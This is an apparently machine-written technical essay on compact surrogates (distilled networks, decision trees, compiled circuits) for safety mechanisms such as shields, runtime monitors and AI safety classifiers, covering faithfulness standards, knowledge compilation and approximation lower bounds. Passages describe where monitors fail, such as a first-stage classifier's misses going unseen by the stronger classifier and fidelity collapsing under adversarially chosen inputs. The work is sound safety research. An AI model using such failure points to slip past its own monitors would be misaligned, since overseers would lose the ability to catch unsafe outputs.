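# When a compact surrogate can faithfully represent an AI safety mechanism

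## What a surrogate is and what it can be faithful to

A surrogate is a small model built to imitate a larger one. In AI safety, the larger one is often a safety mechanism, meaning software that prevents or flags dangerous outcomes. Many safety mechanisms are too big to read. Some are tables with hundreds of thousands of rows, and others are large neural networks. A decision tree with a dozen nodes or a small logic circuit takes far less memory, and an engineer can check it or show it to an inspector. Whether it is faithful depends on what people want from it, because "faithful" can mean at least five things, some much more demanding than others.

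### Controllers, shields, monitors and classifiers

A controller, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy, maps each state of a system to an action or a set of allowed actions. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of cruise control, where the state consists of the speed of the driver's car, the speed of the car in front and the distance between them. For each state, the controller lists which of three actions it allows: decelerating, staying in neutral or accelerating. The controller runs in a closed loop, so each action changes the next input. If the car accelerates now, the gap is smaller a second later. One wrong action by a surrogate can therefore lead the car into states that the original controller would never have visited.

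A shield prevents a controller from taking unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield in advance from a coarse model of the environment and a safety specification, which describes what should never happen. For example, one specification requires that the level of a water tank never fall below one litre. The shield must also rule out states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, such as a car being too close to a cliff to brake in time. It can either give the controller a list of safe actions or correct the controller's choice afterwards. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first method, with a yes/no mask over the actions at every training step.

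A monitor watches a system without intervening. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as following a running system step by step and giving a verdict on whether the behaviour so far has violated the specification, guarantees that the specification will be satisfied, or leaves the question open.

A safety classifier sorts content roughly the way a spam filter sorts mail. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes input classifiers, which screen what goes into an AI system, from output classifiers, which screen what comes out.

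All of these mechanisms block some cases and allow others, if an alarm counts as blocking. A surrogate can therefore make two kinds of error. It can allow a case that the original blocks, which is a miss, or block a case that the original allows, which is a false alarm. Both are judged against the original rather than the real danger, so a mistake that the surrogate copies from the original counts as neither.

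False alarms and misses are seldom equally serious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard at Anthropic in which a small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a stronger classifier roughly three times its size. A false alarm by the small classifier uses some extra computing, because the system escalates the exchange instead of refusing it. A miss goes uncorrected because the stronger classifier never sees the exchange. The small classifier therefore stands in for the stronger one on about nine exchanges out of ten, although it was not trained to copy it. Google and OpenAI also screen in stages, according to *Exstill* (2026).

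### Distillation and compilation

Distillation means training the surrogate on the original's outputs for a sample of inputs. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. In that paper, a small network learns from the probabilities that a large one assigns to every possible answer. Even the probabilities of wrong answers are informative, because they show, for example, whether a handwritten 2 looks more like a 3 or a 7. On a digit recognition test, the large network made 67 errors, a small network with ordinary training made 146, and the same small network with distillation made 74.

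Distillation does not guarantee that a small network will match the large one on inputs outside the training sample, and dangerous cases are often missing from that sample. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training inputs. The network then made 206 test errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of the errors came from one parameter, the bias for the class "3", which was too low. When they raised it, the total fell to 109 errors, with 14 on threes. The small network had learned a great deal about threes from the large one's outputs on other digits, but correcting the bias required threes to test on.

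Compilation translates a function into another representation that computes the same function on every input, though the result need not be small. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) shows a college-admission classifier that computes probabilities compiled into a small decision diagram. The diagram admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a high grade average, work experience or a previous application. These four yes/no features give sixteen kinds of applicant, and the diagram is guaranteed to make the same decision as the classifier on all of them. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) applies the idea to neural networks. It turns each neuron into a logic circuit, joins the circuits, and reworks the result until the answers to certain questions about it are easy to compute.

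### Three uses of a surrogate

When a surrogate replaces the original, only the surrogate's own safety matters. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) studies small networks that replace collision-avoidance tables too large for certified aircraft hardware. Simulations cover only finitely many encounters, so Julian and Kochenderfer computed every way an encounter could unfold under the networks' advice, given limits on how the aircraft move. They could then prove some of the networks safe. The proofs cover the networks and aircraft in closed loop and don't depend on whether the networks agree with the original tables.

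This freedom requires a definition of safety that is separate from the original. When the original is itself the specification, the surrogate must agree with it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) treats a collision-avoidance table as the specification and requires the surrogate to give the same advice in every state of the table's grid, which the paper calls "strictly stronger" than an accuracy target.

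Other surrogates are used for proofs. The original keeps running but is too complicated to verify, so engineers prove a property of the surrogate and need that property to hold for the original too. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) states that its framework verifies a probabilistic abstraction, "not neural policies directly". The distilled decision trees agree with the neural policies 97.9% of the time. Extending a proof about the trees to the other 2.1% requires a further argument about how much harm those cases can do. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, avoid this problem by distilling a network into a decision tree, verifying the tree, and using it as the controller. Because the tree replaces the network, the proof applies directly to the system that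 runs.

The remaining use is explanation, where the original runs and people read the surrogate to learn what the original does. Wherever the two disagree, the surrogate gives a false account of the running system. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explanations "must be wrong", because nobody would need the original if an explanation matched it perfectly. If an explanation is right 90% of the time but readers cannot tell which cases it gets wrong, they have little reason to trust it in any particular case. A compiled diagram avoids such errors, but it supports Rudin's point about not needing the original, since one could run the diagram and discard the classifier.

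Rudin also objects that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, which even perfect agreement does not rule out. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race might reproduce the predictions well, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the original model uses race. All the standards defined below compare only behaviour, not the computation that produces it.

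The same disagreement between a surrogate and its original can be a gain in one use and a fault in another. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports distilled networks that were more accurate than the teacher networks they learned from, which is possible only if the two disagree. Such a network improves on its teacher as a replacement but misrepresents it as an explanation, because it gives correct answers where the teacher makes mistakes.

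### Five standards of faithfulness

Write f for the original, s for the surrogate and D for a probability distribution over inputs.

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Equality | s(x) = f(x) for every input x |
| Fidelity on D | s(x) = f(x) for a large share of inputs drawn from D |
| Equal reward | In closed loop, s earns as much as f |
| Same safety property | In closed loop, s never enters a state that the specification forbids, just as f never does |
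| No misses | s never allows what f forbids |

A surrogate with no misses is a conservative surrogate. Equality implies everything else in the table, and nothing else in the table implies equality.

Fidelity is the easiest standard to report because it needs only a sample. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) defines it both as the share of a given set of examples on which the surrogate and the original agree and as the probability that they agree under a distribution. Under either definition, fidelity depends on the inputs. For example, a surrogate thermostat that never turns the heating on has perfect fidelity on a sample of July days. High agreement can also occur without imitation. Stanton and colleagues point out that two models with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if they were developed independently.

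Two robots that walk round a pillar, one always on the left and one always on the right, earn equal reward if the paths are equally long, but they disagree at the pillar every time. Reward and fidelity can even rank surrogates in opposite orders. Bastani and colleagues construct a task of T steps in which the original earns a reward of T. The rule "always go left" earns nothing, although the share of steps on which it disagrees with the original shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The rule "always go right" loses less than one unit of reward, although its share of disagreements does not shrink. The rankings differ because one wrong action in a critical state forfeits all later reward.

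The cruise control example shows that a surrogate can keep a safety property and lose nearly everything else. Ashok and colleagues' original controller is a 418 MB table, which their software can shrink to a decision tree with three nodes. This tree only slows the car down until it reaches minimum speed. The car never hits the one in front, but the tree does nothing to keep it close, which was the secondary goal. The safety guarantee survives because the tree covers every state in the table and keeps at least one of the actions the original allowed there. But other kinds of goals, such as reaching a destination, can fail if a state permits both waiting and moving on and the tree keeps only waiting. A different tree, with eleven nodes, keeps all the permitted actions, but the researchers had to supply formulas from the equations of motion to find it.

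A conservative surrogate inherits the original's safety, provided that every state keeps an allowed action. But a safe surrogate need not be conservative. Suppose the original forbids accelerating at any gap under 50 metres, although 40 metres would be enough for safety. A surrogate that forbids accelerating only under 45 metres is still safe, but it has misses because it allows accelerating at gaps between 45 and 50 metres, where the original forbids it.

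### A monitor with twenty inputs

Suppose a monitor in a chemical plant reads twenty yes/no sensors and stops the process for 100 of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible readings. Here are three surrogates for the monitor, with fidelity measured by weighting all possible readings equally.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never block | 99.99% | 100 | 0 |
| Block the 100 readings and 100 harmless ones | 99.99% | 0 | 100 |
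| Always block | 0.01% | 0 | 1,048,476 |

"Never block" misses every dangerous state and the second surrogate misses none, yet they have exactly the same fidelity. Fidelity counts all errors equally, so when blocked states are rare, high fidelity is almost no evidence that a surrogate handles them correctly. Measured as a share of the blocked readings, the error of "never block" is 100%. Theorists distinguish these two standards as weak and strong approximation.

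Testing at random does not help much. With 10,000 readings drawn uniformly, "never block" has a 39% chance of agreeing with the monitor on all of them. A 95% chance of seeing at least one miss takes about 31,000 draws. A tester who can draw from the blocked readings needs only one draw. The distribution of readings can also change after the test. If half the readings come from the blocked hundred, fidelity falls to 50%, and if an attacker chooses the readings, it can fall to zero.

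### What a stricter standard costs

Guaranteeing that a surrogate never errs in the unsafe direction makes it less accurate. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, built a network to replace a heavy aircraft simulation whose output must never be too low. An ordinary network had a typical error of 3.3 but matched or exceeded the simulation's value at only 65.1% of test points. The network with a guarantee had an error of 309.3. An aircraft using it would take the action in question less often, but only when the action is certain to be safe. They also trained a network after adding 300 to every training value. Its error was 302.6, close to that of the guaranteed network, and its output was never too low at any test point, but there is no proof that this holds for other inputs. The guaranteed network has such a proof, which assumes that the simulated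 quantity never falls when an input rises.

A surrogate needs extra memory to match the original exactly. Christensen and colleagues pair a small network with a table of every grid state where the network errs. Their two systems take 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, compared with at least 4 GiB for a full table. This comparison overstates the saving because the 4 GiB table is for a richer system than the simplified ones they compressed. For those simplified systems, a plain list with one byte of advice per grid state would give the same answers and take about 2 and 35 MiB. The guarantee covers only grid states, so an aircraft between two grid points gets the advice for the nearest one.

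Anyone who proposes a surrogate for a safety mechanism therefore has to determine which of these standards the surrogate's use requires, how large the surrogate must be to meet that standard, and what evidence would show that it does.

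## When an exact representation can be small

Equality is the strictest of the five standards, but an exact representation can still be small. One function of twenty inputs takes more than a million leaves as a decision tree but only 41 nodes as a diagram whose branches can rejoin, and both are exact. The size of an exact representation therefore depends on its form as well as on the function.

The field of knowledge compilation studies this dependence. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011), a survey first published in 2002, compares more than a dozen "languages", which are families of circuits and diagrams that obey certain rules. It ranks them by how small their representations can be and by which questions a computer can answer quickly from them. A rule that makes more questions easy to answer usually makes the representations of some functions much larger.

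### Circuits, diagrams and trees

Suppose a monitor has three yes/no sensors that report whether a reactor is hot, whether its pressure is high and whether its relief valve is shut. The monitor stops the reactor when "hot and (high or shut)" is true, which happens for three of the eight possible combinations of readings.

That formula is already in negation normal form (NNF), which allows "and", "or" and "not" but applies "not" only to single inputs. Every yes/no function can be written in NNF. The form alone doesn't help an auditor, because there is no fast method for checking whether an arbitrary NNF formula ever outputs "stop", unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

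An NNF is decomposable if no input appears on both sides of the same "and". "Hot and (high or shut)" is decomposable, but "(hot or high) and (hot or shut)" is not, because "hot" appears on both sides. To find inputs that make an "and" true in a decomposable circuit, or DNNF, a computer can solve each side separately. The two solutions can't conflict because the sides share no inputs.

Determinism requires that at most one branch of an "or" be true at a time. "High or shut" fails because the pressure can be high while the valve is shut. "High or (not high and shut)" computes the same thing and passes. A circuit that is both decomposable and deterministic is a d-DNNF, and counting is easy with one because you multiply at each "and" and add at each "or". In "hot and (high or (not high and shut))", the branch "high" covers two readings of the pressure and valve sensors, since the valve can be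 open or shut, and the other branch covers one. The total is 1 × (2 + 1) = 3. The same sum for "high or shut" would give four, because it would count the reading with high pressure and a shut valve twice.

An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) is a flowchart that tests one input at a time, in the same order along every path. The monitor's diagram has three tests and two endpoints. It tests "hot" first. If the reactor isn't hot, the answer is "allow". If it is, the diagram tests "high", where yes leads to "stop" and no leads to a test of "shut", whose result decides the answer. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* (Bryant, 1992) reduces a full tree of tests to such a diagram by merging identical endpoints, merging tests that have the same input and the same successors, and deleting any test whose two outcomes lead to the same place. For a given order of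 inputs, a function always reduces to the same diagram, so two functions are equal exactly when their diagrams in that order match.

A decision tree is a flowchart whose branches never merge, although it can test inputs in different orders on different branches. The monitor's tree has three tests and four leaves. Because only one path leads to each leaf, a tree is easy to follow but sometimes enormous. OBDDs and decision trees are special cases of d-DNNF, as long as no path tests the same input twice. A test of "hot" amounts to "(hot and ...) or (not hot and ...)", and these two branches can't both be true.

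Darwiche and Marquis define succinctness as follows. Language L₁ is at least as succinct as L₂ if there is a polynomial p such that every representation α in L₂ has an equivalent representation β in L₁ with

|β| ≤ p(|α|),

where the bars stand for size, measured as the number of connections. L₁ is strictly more succinct if the reverse doesn't hold. Under this definition even a squaring of the size counts as no difference, so only very large gaps register. The definition also requires only that β exist, and finding it may take a very long time. DNNF is strictly more succinct than d-DNNF, d-DNNF than OBDD, and OBDD than a plain list of all the accepted inputs.

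### What an auditor can ask

Below, "quickly" means in time polynomial in the size of the representation. The results are Darwiche and Marquis's, restated as questions about a monitor.

| Auditor's question | Technical name | Languages that allow a quick answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any reading on which the monitor stops the process? | Consistency | DNNF, d-DNNF, OBDD |
| Does it stop the process only when the reactor is hot? | Clausal entailment | DNNF, d-DNNF, OBDD |
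| Does it stop the process whenever the reactor is hot and the pressure high? | Implicant check | d-DNNF, OBDD |
| Does it stop the process on every reading? | Validity | d-DNNF, OBDD |
| On how many readings does it stop the process? | Model counting | d-DNNF, OBDD |
| Do two monitors agree on every reading? | Equivalence | OBDD |
| Does the surrogate stop the process whenever the original does? | Sentential entailment | OBDDs with the same input order |

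An auditor may want to count a surrogate's misses as well as check whether it is conservative. If the surrogate and the original are OBDDs with the same variable order, a computer can reverse the surrogate's answers, join the result to the original with an "and", and count the readings that make the joined diagram true. Suppose a surrogate for the reactor monitor stops the process only when the reactor is hot and the pressure is high. The joined diagram is then true for one of the eight possible readings, in which the reactor is hot, the pressure is normal and the valve is shut, so the surrogate has one miss.

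Misses can't be counted quickly for two d-DNNFs unless P = NP, because a count of zero would show that the surrogate is conservative, and d-DNNFs don't allow a quick check of that. But the auditor needs only one d-DNNF when the standard is a simple rule. For example, suppose a monitor with twenty sensors should stop the process whenever two particular sensors are on. The auditor sets those two sensors to on in the circuit, counts the readings for which it gives "stop", and subtracts the count from 2¹⁸ = 262,144 to get the number of readings that the monitor wrongly allows. If the sensors are statistically independent and their probabilities are known, a similar pass through the circuit gives the probability of such a reading.

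None of this makes the circuit readable. Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write fairly easily from languages suited to computation, and note that the most powerful computational languages are unsuitable for people to interpret directly. An auditor would query a large d-DNNF like a database.

### Parity and paired pumps

The parity function is true when an odd number of its inputs are true. Flipping any input always changes the answer, so a decision tree has to test every input on every path, and twenty inputs require 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. After each input, an OBDD can merge all the paths with an even number of true inputs so far into one node and all those with an odd number into another. It needs one node for the first input, two for each of the other nineteen and two endpoints, for a total of 41. A twenty-first input would double the number of leaves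 in the tree but add only two nodes to the OBDD.

Parity also requires a large surrogate when the surrogate works by comparing inputs with stored examples. In *Boolean Nearest Neighbor Language in the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Čepek and Glišić (2024) study representations that give each input the answer of the closest stored example. Parity on n variables needs all 2ⁿ possible inputs as stored examples, because every input's nearest neighbours have the opposite answer. The majority function on an odd number of variables needs only two examples, all true and all false, although a flat list of "and" or "or" rules for majority grows exponentially with the number of variables.

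Even within one language, small choices can matter a great deal. Suppose a plant has n pairs of pumps, and a monitor stops the process when both pumps in any pair have failed. With x and y standing for failures, the function is

(x₁ and y₁) or (x₂ and y₂) or ... or (xₙ and yₙ).

For n pairs of pumps, an OBDD that tests partners one after the other has 2n test nodes and two endpoints, or 2n + 2 nodes in total. Bryant shows that testing all the x inputs before any y input takes 2(2ⁿ − 1) test nodes, or 2ⁿ⁺¹ nodes with the endpoints. Each of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of failure among the x pumps leaves a different condition on the y pumps, so the diagram can't merge any of them. Ten pairs take 22 nodes in the good order and 2,048 in the bad one. Twenty pairs take 42 nodes in the good order and 2,097,152 in the bad one.

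A decision tree grows this way whatever order it checks the pumps in. With n pairs, there are 2ⁿ readings in which exactly one pump of each pair has failed, and the monitor allows all of them. A path can end in "allow" only after finding a working pump in every pair. Each of these readings has only one working pump per pair, so no two of them can end at the same leaf. Twenty pairs therefore need more than a million leaves.

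The engineer has to know or guess which inputs belong together, and Bryant describes heuristics that derive a good order from the wiring of a logic circuit. The order hardly matters if the answer depends only on how many inputs are true, as in "at least half the sensors are on", because the OBDD then grows at most quadratically with the number of inputs in any order. Multiplication requires a large OBDD in every order. According to lecture slides with the same title as Bryant's paper, representing all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier takes 40,563,945 nodes, and each further bit multiplies that number by 2.86. At that rate, a 24-bit multiplier would need about 180 billion nodes. A monitor that multiplies two measured quantities, such as a speed and a time, may also need too many nodes to be practical.

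### Proving that no small circuit exists

If a compiler fails to find a small circuit, a better compiler might still find one. Ruling this out requires an argument about every possible circuit in the language. *Knowledge Compilation Meets Communication Complexity* (Bova, Capelli and colleagues, 2016) gives a general argument of this kind for DNNFs, which also covers d-DNNFs and OBDDs because they are kinds of DNNF.

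The argument uses rectangles, which are sets of readings formed by splitting the inputs into two groups, choosing some settings of each group, and taking every combination. If two readings belong to a rectangle, swapping their settings of the second group gives two readings that also belong to it. A rectangle cover of a function is a collection of rectangles that together contain all the readings the function accepts and no others.

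Bova and colleagues prove that a function with a DNNF of s gates has a cover of at most s balanced rectangles, meaning that both groups in each rectangle contain at least a third of the inputs. For any accepted reading, they start at the circuit's output and trace the part that makes it true, following every branch of each "and" and one true branch of each "or". Because the circuit is decomposable, this trace is a tree in which no input appears twice. When two traces pass through the same gate, swapping the parts below that gate gives another valid trace. The readings whose traces pass through the gate therefore form a rectangle, with the inputs below the gate as one group. Bova and colleagues build the cover by choosing a gate with between one third and two thirds of the inputs below it, recording its rectangle, deleting the gate and repeating until the circuit accepts nothing. Once too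 few inputs remain for such a gate, the whole remaining circuit supplies the last rectangle. Every round removes at least one gate, so there are at most s rounds. If the circuit is deterministic, the rectangles don't overlap.

It follows that a function that needs many rectangles has no small DNNF. With the x pumps in one group and the y pumps in the other, covering the readings that the monitor allows takes at least 2ⁿ rectangles. This follows from the 2ⁿ readings in which exactly one pump of each pair has failed. Any two of them differ in some pair, where the x pump has failed in the first reading and the y pump in the second. A rectangle containing both readings would also contain the one that combines the x pumps of the first with the y pumps of the second, in which both pumps of that pair have failed. The monitor blocks that reading, so each of the 2ⁿ readings needs its own rectangle.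 *Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation (Extended Version)* (2017) uses this kind of argument for a closely related function.

This bound holds only for circuits that separate the x pumps from the y pumps, so it doesn't apply to the OBDD with 2n + 2 nodes, which keeps partners together. A lower bound for a whole language requires a function that needs many rectangles under every balanced split. Bova and colleagues take one from earlier work on communication complexity. Its inputs are the possible links between n points, and it accepts a network if it contains none of the triangles on a certain list. The specification is short because the list has on the order of n² triangles, and each one requires only that at least one of its three links be absent. But every DNNF for this function has at least 2^(cn²) gates for some constant c above zero. Safety specifications can also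 be lists of forbidden combinations, and even a short, readable list may have no DNNF of manageable size.

Some functions have a small DNNF but no small d-DNNF. One example uses an n-by-n grid of inputs, with one condition on the rows and another on the columns. Each condition has an OBDD of size proportional to n², so joining them with an "or" gives a small DNNF. This DNNF isn't deterministic, because both conditions can hold at once, and every d-DNNF for the same function is exponentially large in n. Requiring a representation that supports counting can therefore make it exponentially larger.

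Darwiche and Marquis had established some of these gaps only under an unproved assumption in complexity theory. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) removed the assumption for lists of rules like the triangle list, and the rectangle method later gave a simpler proof. Researchers still use the method. *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) proves a new lower bound using a game in which one player builds a cover and the other tries to make it large. *Structured d-DNNF Is Not Closed Under Negation* (2024) shows that a small circuit for the readings a monitor blocks doesn't guarantee a small one for the readings it allows, when both circuits are d-DNNFs whose "and" gates all divide the inputs according to one shared tree. Because such proofs use functions constructed to be hard, they show that no compiler can produce small circuits for every specification,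 but not how large the circuit for a particular monitor will be.

A small circuit can also exist but be hard to compute. Many compilers work from the bottom up, building a circuit for each rule in a list and joining them one by one. In *Lower Bounds on Intermediate Results in Bottom-Up Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet and Mengel (2021) construct lists of rules that are together equivalent to a single input z. Each rule requires z or one condition from a set that cannot all hold at once, so z must be true. The final circuit has one node, but every bottom-up compilation produces an intermediate circuit of exponential size, whatever the order of the rules. A compiler running out of memory is therefore weak evidence that the function is complicated.

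### Classifiers that researchers have compiled

Much of the practical work concerns Bayesian network classifiers. These model how a hidden cause, such as a disease, affects observable features, and output the most probable class given those features. When the features are discrete, the classifier's decisions form a fixed table, which a circuit can represent exactly. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) compiled simple Bayesian network classifiers into decision diagrams.

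The algorithm in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) fixes the features step by step and checks whether the remaining ones could still change the decision. It does this using the hidden variables that connect the fixed features to the rest. If one class is ahead of all the others for every setting of those variables, the remaining features cannot change the decision, and the algorithm skips them. It solved 492 of 554 test problems with 13 to 30 features, with a limit of four hours each, while the previous method solved 166. On one problem with 22 features, the time fell from 24,374 seconds to 30.

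The circuits for neural networks come from *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*. The networks are small and distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white, 16-by-16-pixel images. Each has two layers of filters, which reduce the image to a 3-by-3 grid, followed by one output neuron. The circuits are sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a kind of d-DNNF that includes OBDDs and can be exponentially smaller than them. Like OBDDs in a shared order, SDDs can be negated and joined quickly, so an auditor could use SDDs to count misses.

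| Original | Yes/no inputs | Size of exact circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifier "TK" | 22 | 5 nodes |
| Bayesian classifier "CNBG" | 22 | 2,453 nodes |
| Bayesian classifier "MDA" | 22 | 2,894 nodes |
| Neural network, 0 or 1 | 256 | 5,900 nodes |
| Neural network, 1 or 2 (first) | 256 | 1,298 nodes |
| Neural network, 1 or 2 (second) | 256 | 203 nodes |

With 22 binary features there are only 4,194,304 possible inputs, and even with 30 features a table with one bit per input would fit in 128 MiB. A computer could therefore store every answer the Bayesian classifiers give, so the circuit is useful mainly because it is small and easy to query. The neural networks have 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs, far too many to list, but a circuit with a few thousand nodes gives the same answer as the network on all of them.

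These networks are restricted, however, to black-or-white inputs and neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 computes "(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B)". A neuron with n inputs may need an OBDD of about 2^(n/2) nodes. If the weights are whole numbers, the size is at most proportional to n times the sum of their absolute values, so rounding the weights to fewer digits can keep the OBDD smaller. The researchers tried this on single neurons with 256 inputs that distinguished 0 from 1. Accuracy was 98.6% with two-digit weights and about 97.8% with one-digit weights. With five-digit weights, all ten attempts to compile a neuron ran out of memory.

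Rounding changes the neuron, so the circuit is exact only for the rounded version. The larger networks raise the same issue because the researchers trained them with smooth activations and then replaced these with 0-or-1 activations before compiling. If the smooth network were the one in use, the circuit would exactly copy only its 0-or-1 surrogate, and someone would still have to measure how well that surrogate matched the original.

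### Computing explanations from the circuit

An auditor can use a compiled circuit to find out why the original reached a particular decision, and the answer holds for every input. One standard answer is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Huang, Izza and colleagues (2021) show in *Efficient Explanations for Knowledge Compilation Languages* that a simple procedure finds such a set quickly in any d-DNNF. The procedure starts with all the input values fixed and releases them one at a time. If releasing an input makes the decision uncertain, the procedure fixes that input again.

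Suppose all three sensors are on and the reactor monitor stops the process. Releasing "hot" makes the decision uncertain, so "hot" stays fixed. Releasing "high" makes no difference, because a hot reactor with a shut valve always triggers a stop. "Shut" then has to stay fixed, which leaves the explanation "hot and shut". If the procedure had released "shut" before "high", it would have found "hot and high". Both explanations are correct and minimal, so a sensor missing from one of them may still matter to the monitor.

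In the digit network, three white pixels in one test image were enough to guarantee the output "0". The network still output "0" for an image constructed to keep those three pixels but otherwise look like a 1. The exact explanation exposed a serious weakness in a network with 98.74% accuracy. A query on the circuit also showed that a block of pixels near the middle of the image had no effect on the output. In a safety monitor, the same query would find a sensor that has no effect.

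Counting can show that two networks with similar accuracy differ in robustness. The two networks for telling 1 from 2 had accuracies of 98.18% and 96.93%. For each network, one circuit represented the images whose classification survives any single pixel change, another represented those that survive any two, and so on. Counting the images in each circuit showed that, averaged over all possible images, changing the first network's answer took 11.77 pixel flips and changing the second's took 3.62. Nearly all possible images are noise, so the averages for real test images, 4.47 and 2.61, are probably more informative. The first network was also more robust on those images, but by a much smaller margin.

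For classifiers with several classes, Zhang and Darwiche also compute the smallest changes that would alter a decision. In their example, a patient with high blood pressure, a positive scan and a normal heart rate is diagnosed with disease type 2. Normal blood pressure would change the diagnosis, and so would a negative scan together with a low heart rate. An auditor can also ask why the diagnosis was not type 0. One answer is that it would have been if the heart rate had been low and the blood pressure had not been high.

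### Starting from the circuit

Some work goes in the opposite direction and builds the network around a circuit. *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (2026) trains networks whose internal units each take at most two values on yes/no inputs, so people can read them as logic gates. The training data contain every possible input, and a network succeeds only if it gets all of them right. Ordinary networks of matched size succeeded slightly more often. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) first learns a circuit and then translates each gate into a small block of a standard neural network, with no error on any yes/no input. The circuit then describes the network exactly, although it may still differ from the function the designers wanted.

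This approach suits new mechanisms with yes/no inputs. It doesn't produce a circuit for a large classifier that is already in use, and the compiled networks above are far smaller than the language-model safeguards that screen conversations. When exact compilation fails, engineers can accept some errors to get a smaller circuit. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) does this during compilation. However, *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (2020) proves that even approximate circuits sometimes have to be large.

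## What changes when a few errors are allowed

An engineer who can't compile a monitor exactly may accept a circuit that gives the wrong answer on a few readings. Whether this allows a much smaller circuit depends on how the errors are counted. In *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation*, de Colnet and Mengel compare two standards. One measures errors as a fraction of all possible readings, and the other measures them as a fraction of the readings that the original monitor accepts. For some functions, a surrogate that accepts nothing meets the first standard, while every d-DNNF circuit that meets the second is exponentially large.

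### Weak and strong approximation

Let f be the original, s the surrogate and x a random input from a distribution D. The surrogate is a weak ε-approximation of f if

Pr[s(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

and a strong ε-approximation if

Pr[s(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε · Pr[f(x) = 1].

For a safety monitor, f(x) = 1 can mean that x is unsafe and should be blocked. This interpretation is not from de Colnet and Mengel, who don't discuss safety. They designed strong approximation for counting, because it ensures that the number of inputs with s(x) = 1 matches the number with f(x) = 1 to within a relative error of ε.

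The chemical plant monitor blocks 100 of 1,048,576 readings. A weak 5% approximation of it may err on up to 52,428 readings, and a strong 5% approximation on up to five. A strong approximation therefore limits the share of unsafe readings that get through. But its error measure combines misses and false alarms, so a surrogate that blocks all 100 unsafe readings and 100 harmless ones has a strong error of 100%, the same as one that blocks nothing.

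Weak approximation also depends on how the designer encodes the inputs. Suppose the designer adds ten binary inputs that only summarise the others, and the monitor never blocks a reading with an inconsistent summary. The number of possible readings grows by a factor of 1,024, but the number of blocked readings stays the same. Under the uniform distribution, the weak error of "never block" therefore falls by a factor of 1,024, while its strong error remains 100%.

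Both standards depend on D. If all readings are equally likely, every pump is out of order half the time, and a paired-pump monitor with twenty pairs blocks 99.7% of readings. "Always block" is then a strong 0.32% approximation, even though it would keep the plant shut permanently. If each pump instead fails independently 1% of the time, the monitor blocks 0.2% of readings, and "never block" is a weak 0.2% approximation.

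De Colnet and Mengel work out when "never block" passes as a weak approximation under the uniform distribution. They consider functions of n inputs that accept at most 2^(αn) readings, with α below 1. These readings make up at most a share 2^(−(1−α)n) of the total, which is below ε once

n > log₂(1/ε) / (1 − α).

With α = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the right-hand side is 13.3, so "never block" is accurate enough for every such function with at least 14 inputs. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1%, the function needs at least 100 inputs. A monitor with 40 inputs and α = 0.5 can block more than a million different readings, and "never block" still agrees with it 99.9999% of the time.

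### Functions that stay large

Some functions are hard to approximate even weakly. De Colnet and Mengel assume that all readings are equally likely and prove that, for every ε below one half, there are functions of n inputs for which any weakly approximating d-DNNF has at least 2^(cn) gates, where c is a positive constant. Earlier work had shown this for OBDDs. The bound can't extend to an ε of one half, because one of the two constant answers is right for at least half the readings.

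Each function in this proof has two groups of inputs and a list of pairs, with one input from each group in every pair. The function accepts a reading if an odd number of the listed pairs have both inputs on. It accepts nearly half of all readings, so always accepting or always rejecting would be wrong on about half of them.

Their other theorem separates the two standards. For every ε below 1, there are functions that "never block" approximates weakly once n is large, but any d-DNNF that strongly approximates them has exponential size. These functions come from linear codes. A linear code is the set of readings that satisfy a list of parity equations, each requiring an even number of certain inputs to be on. The theorem uses n/100 equations. Each independent equation halves the number of accepted readings, so only a very small fraction of all readings is accepted when n is large.

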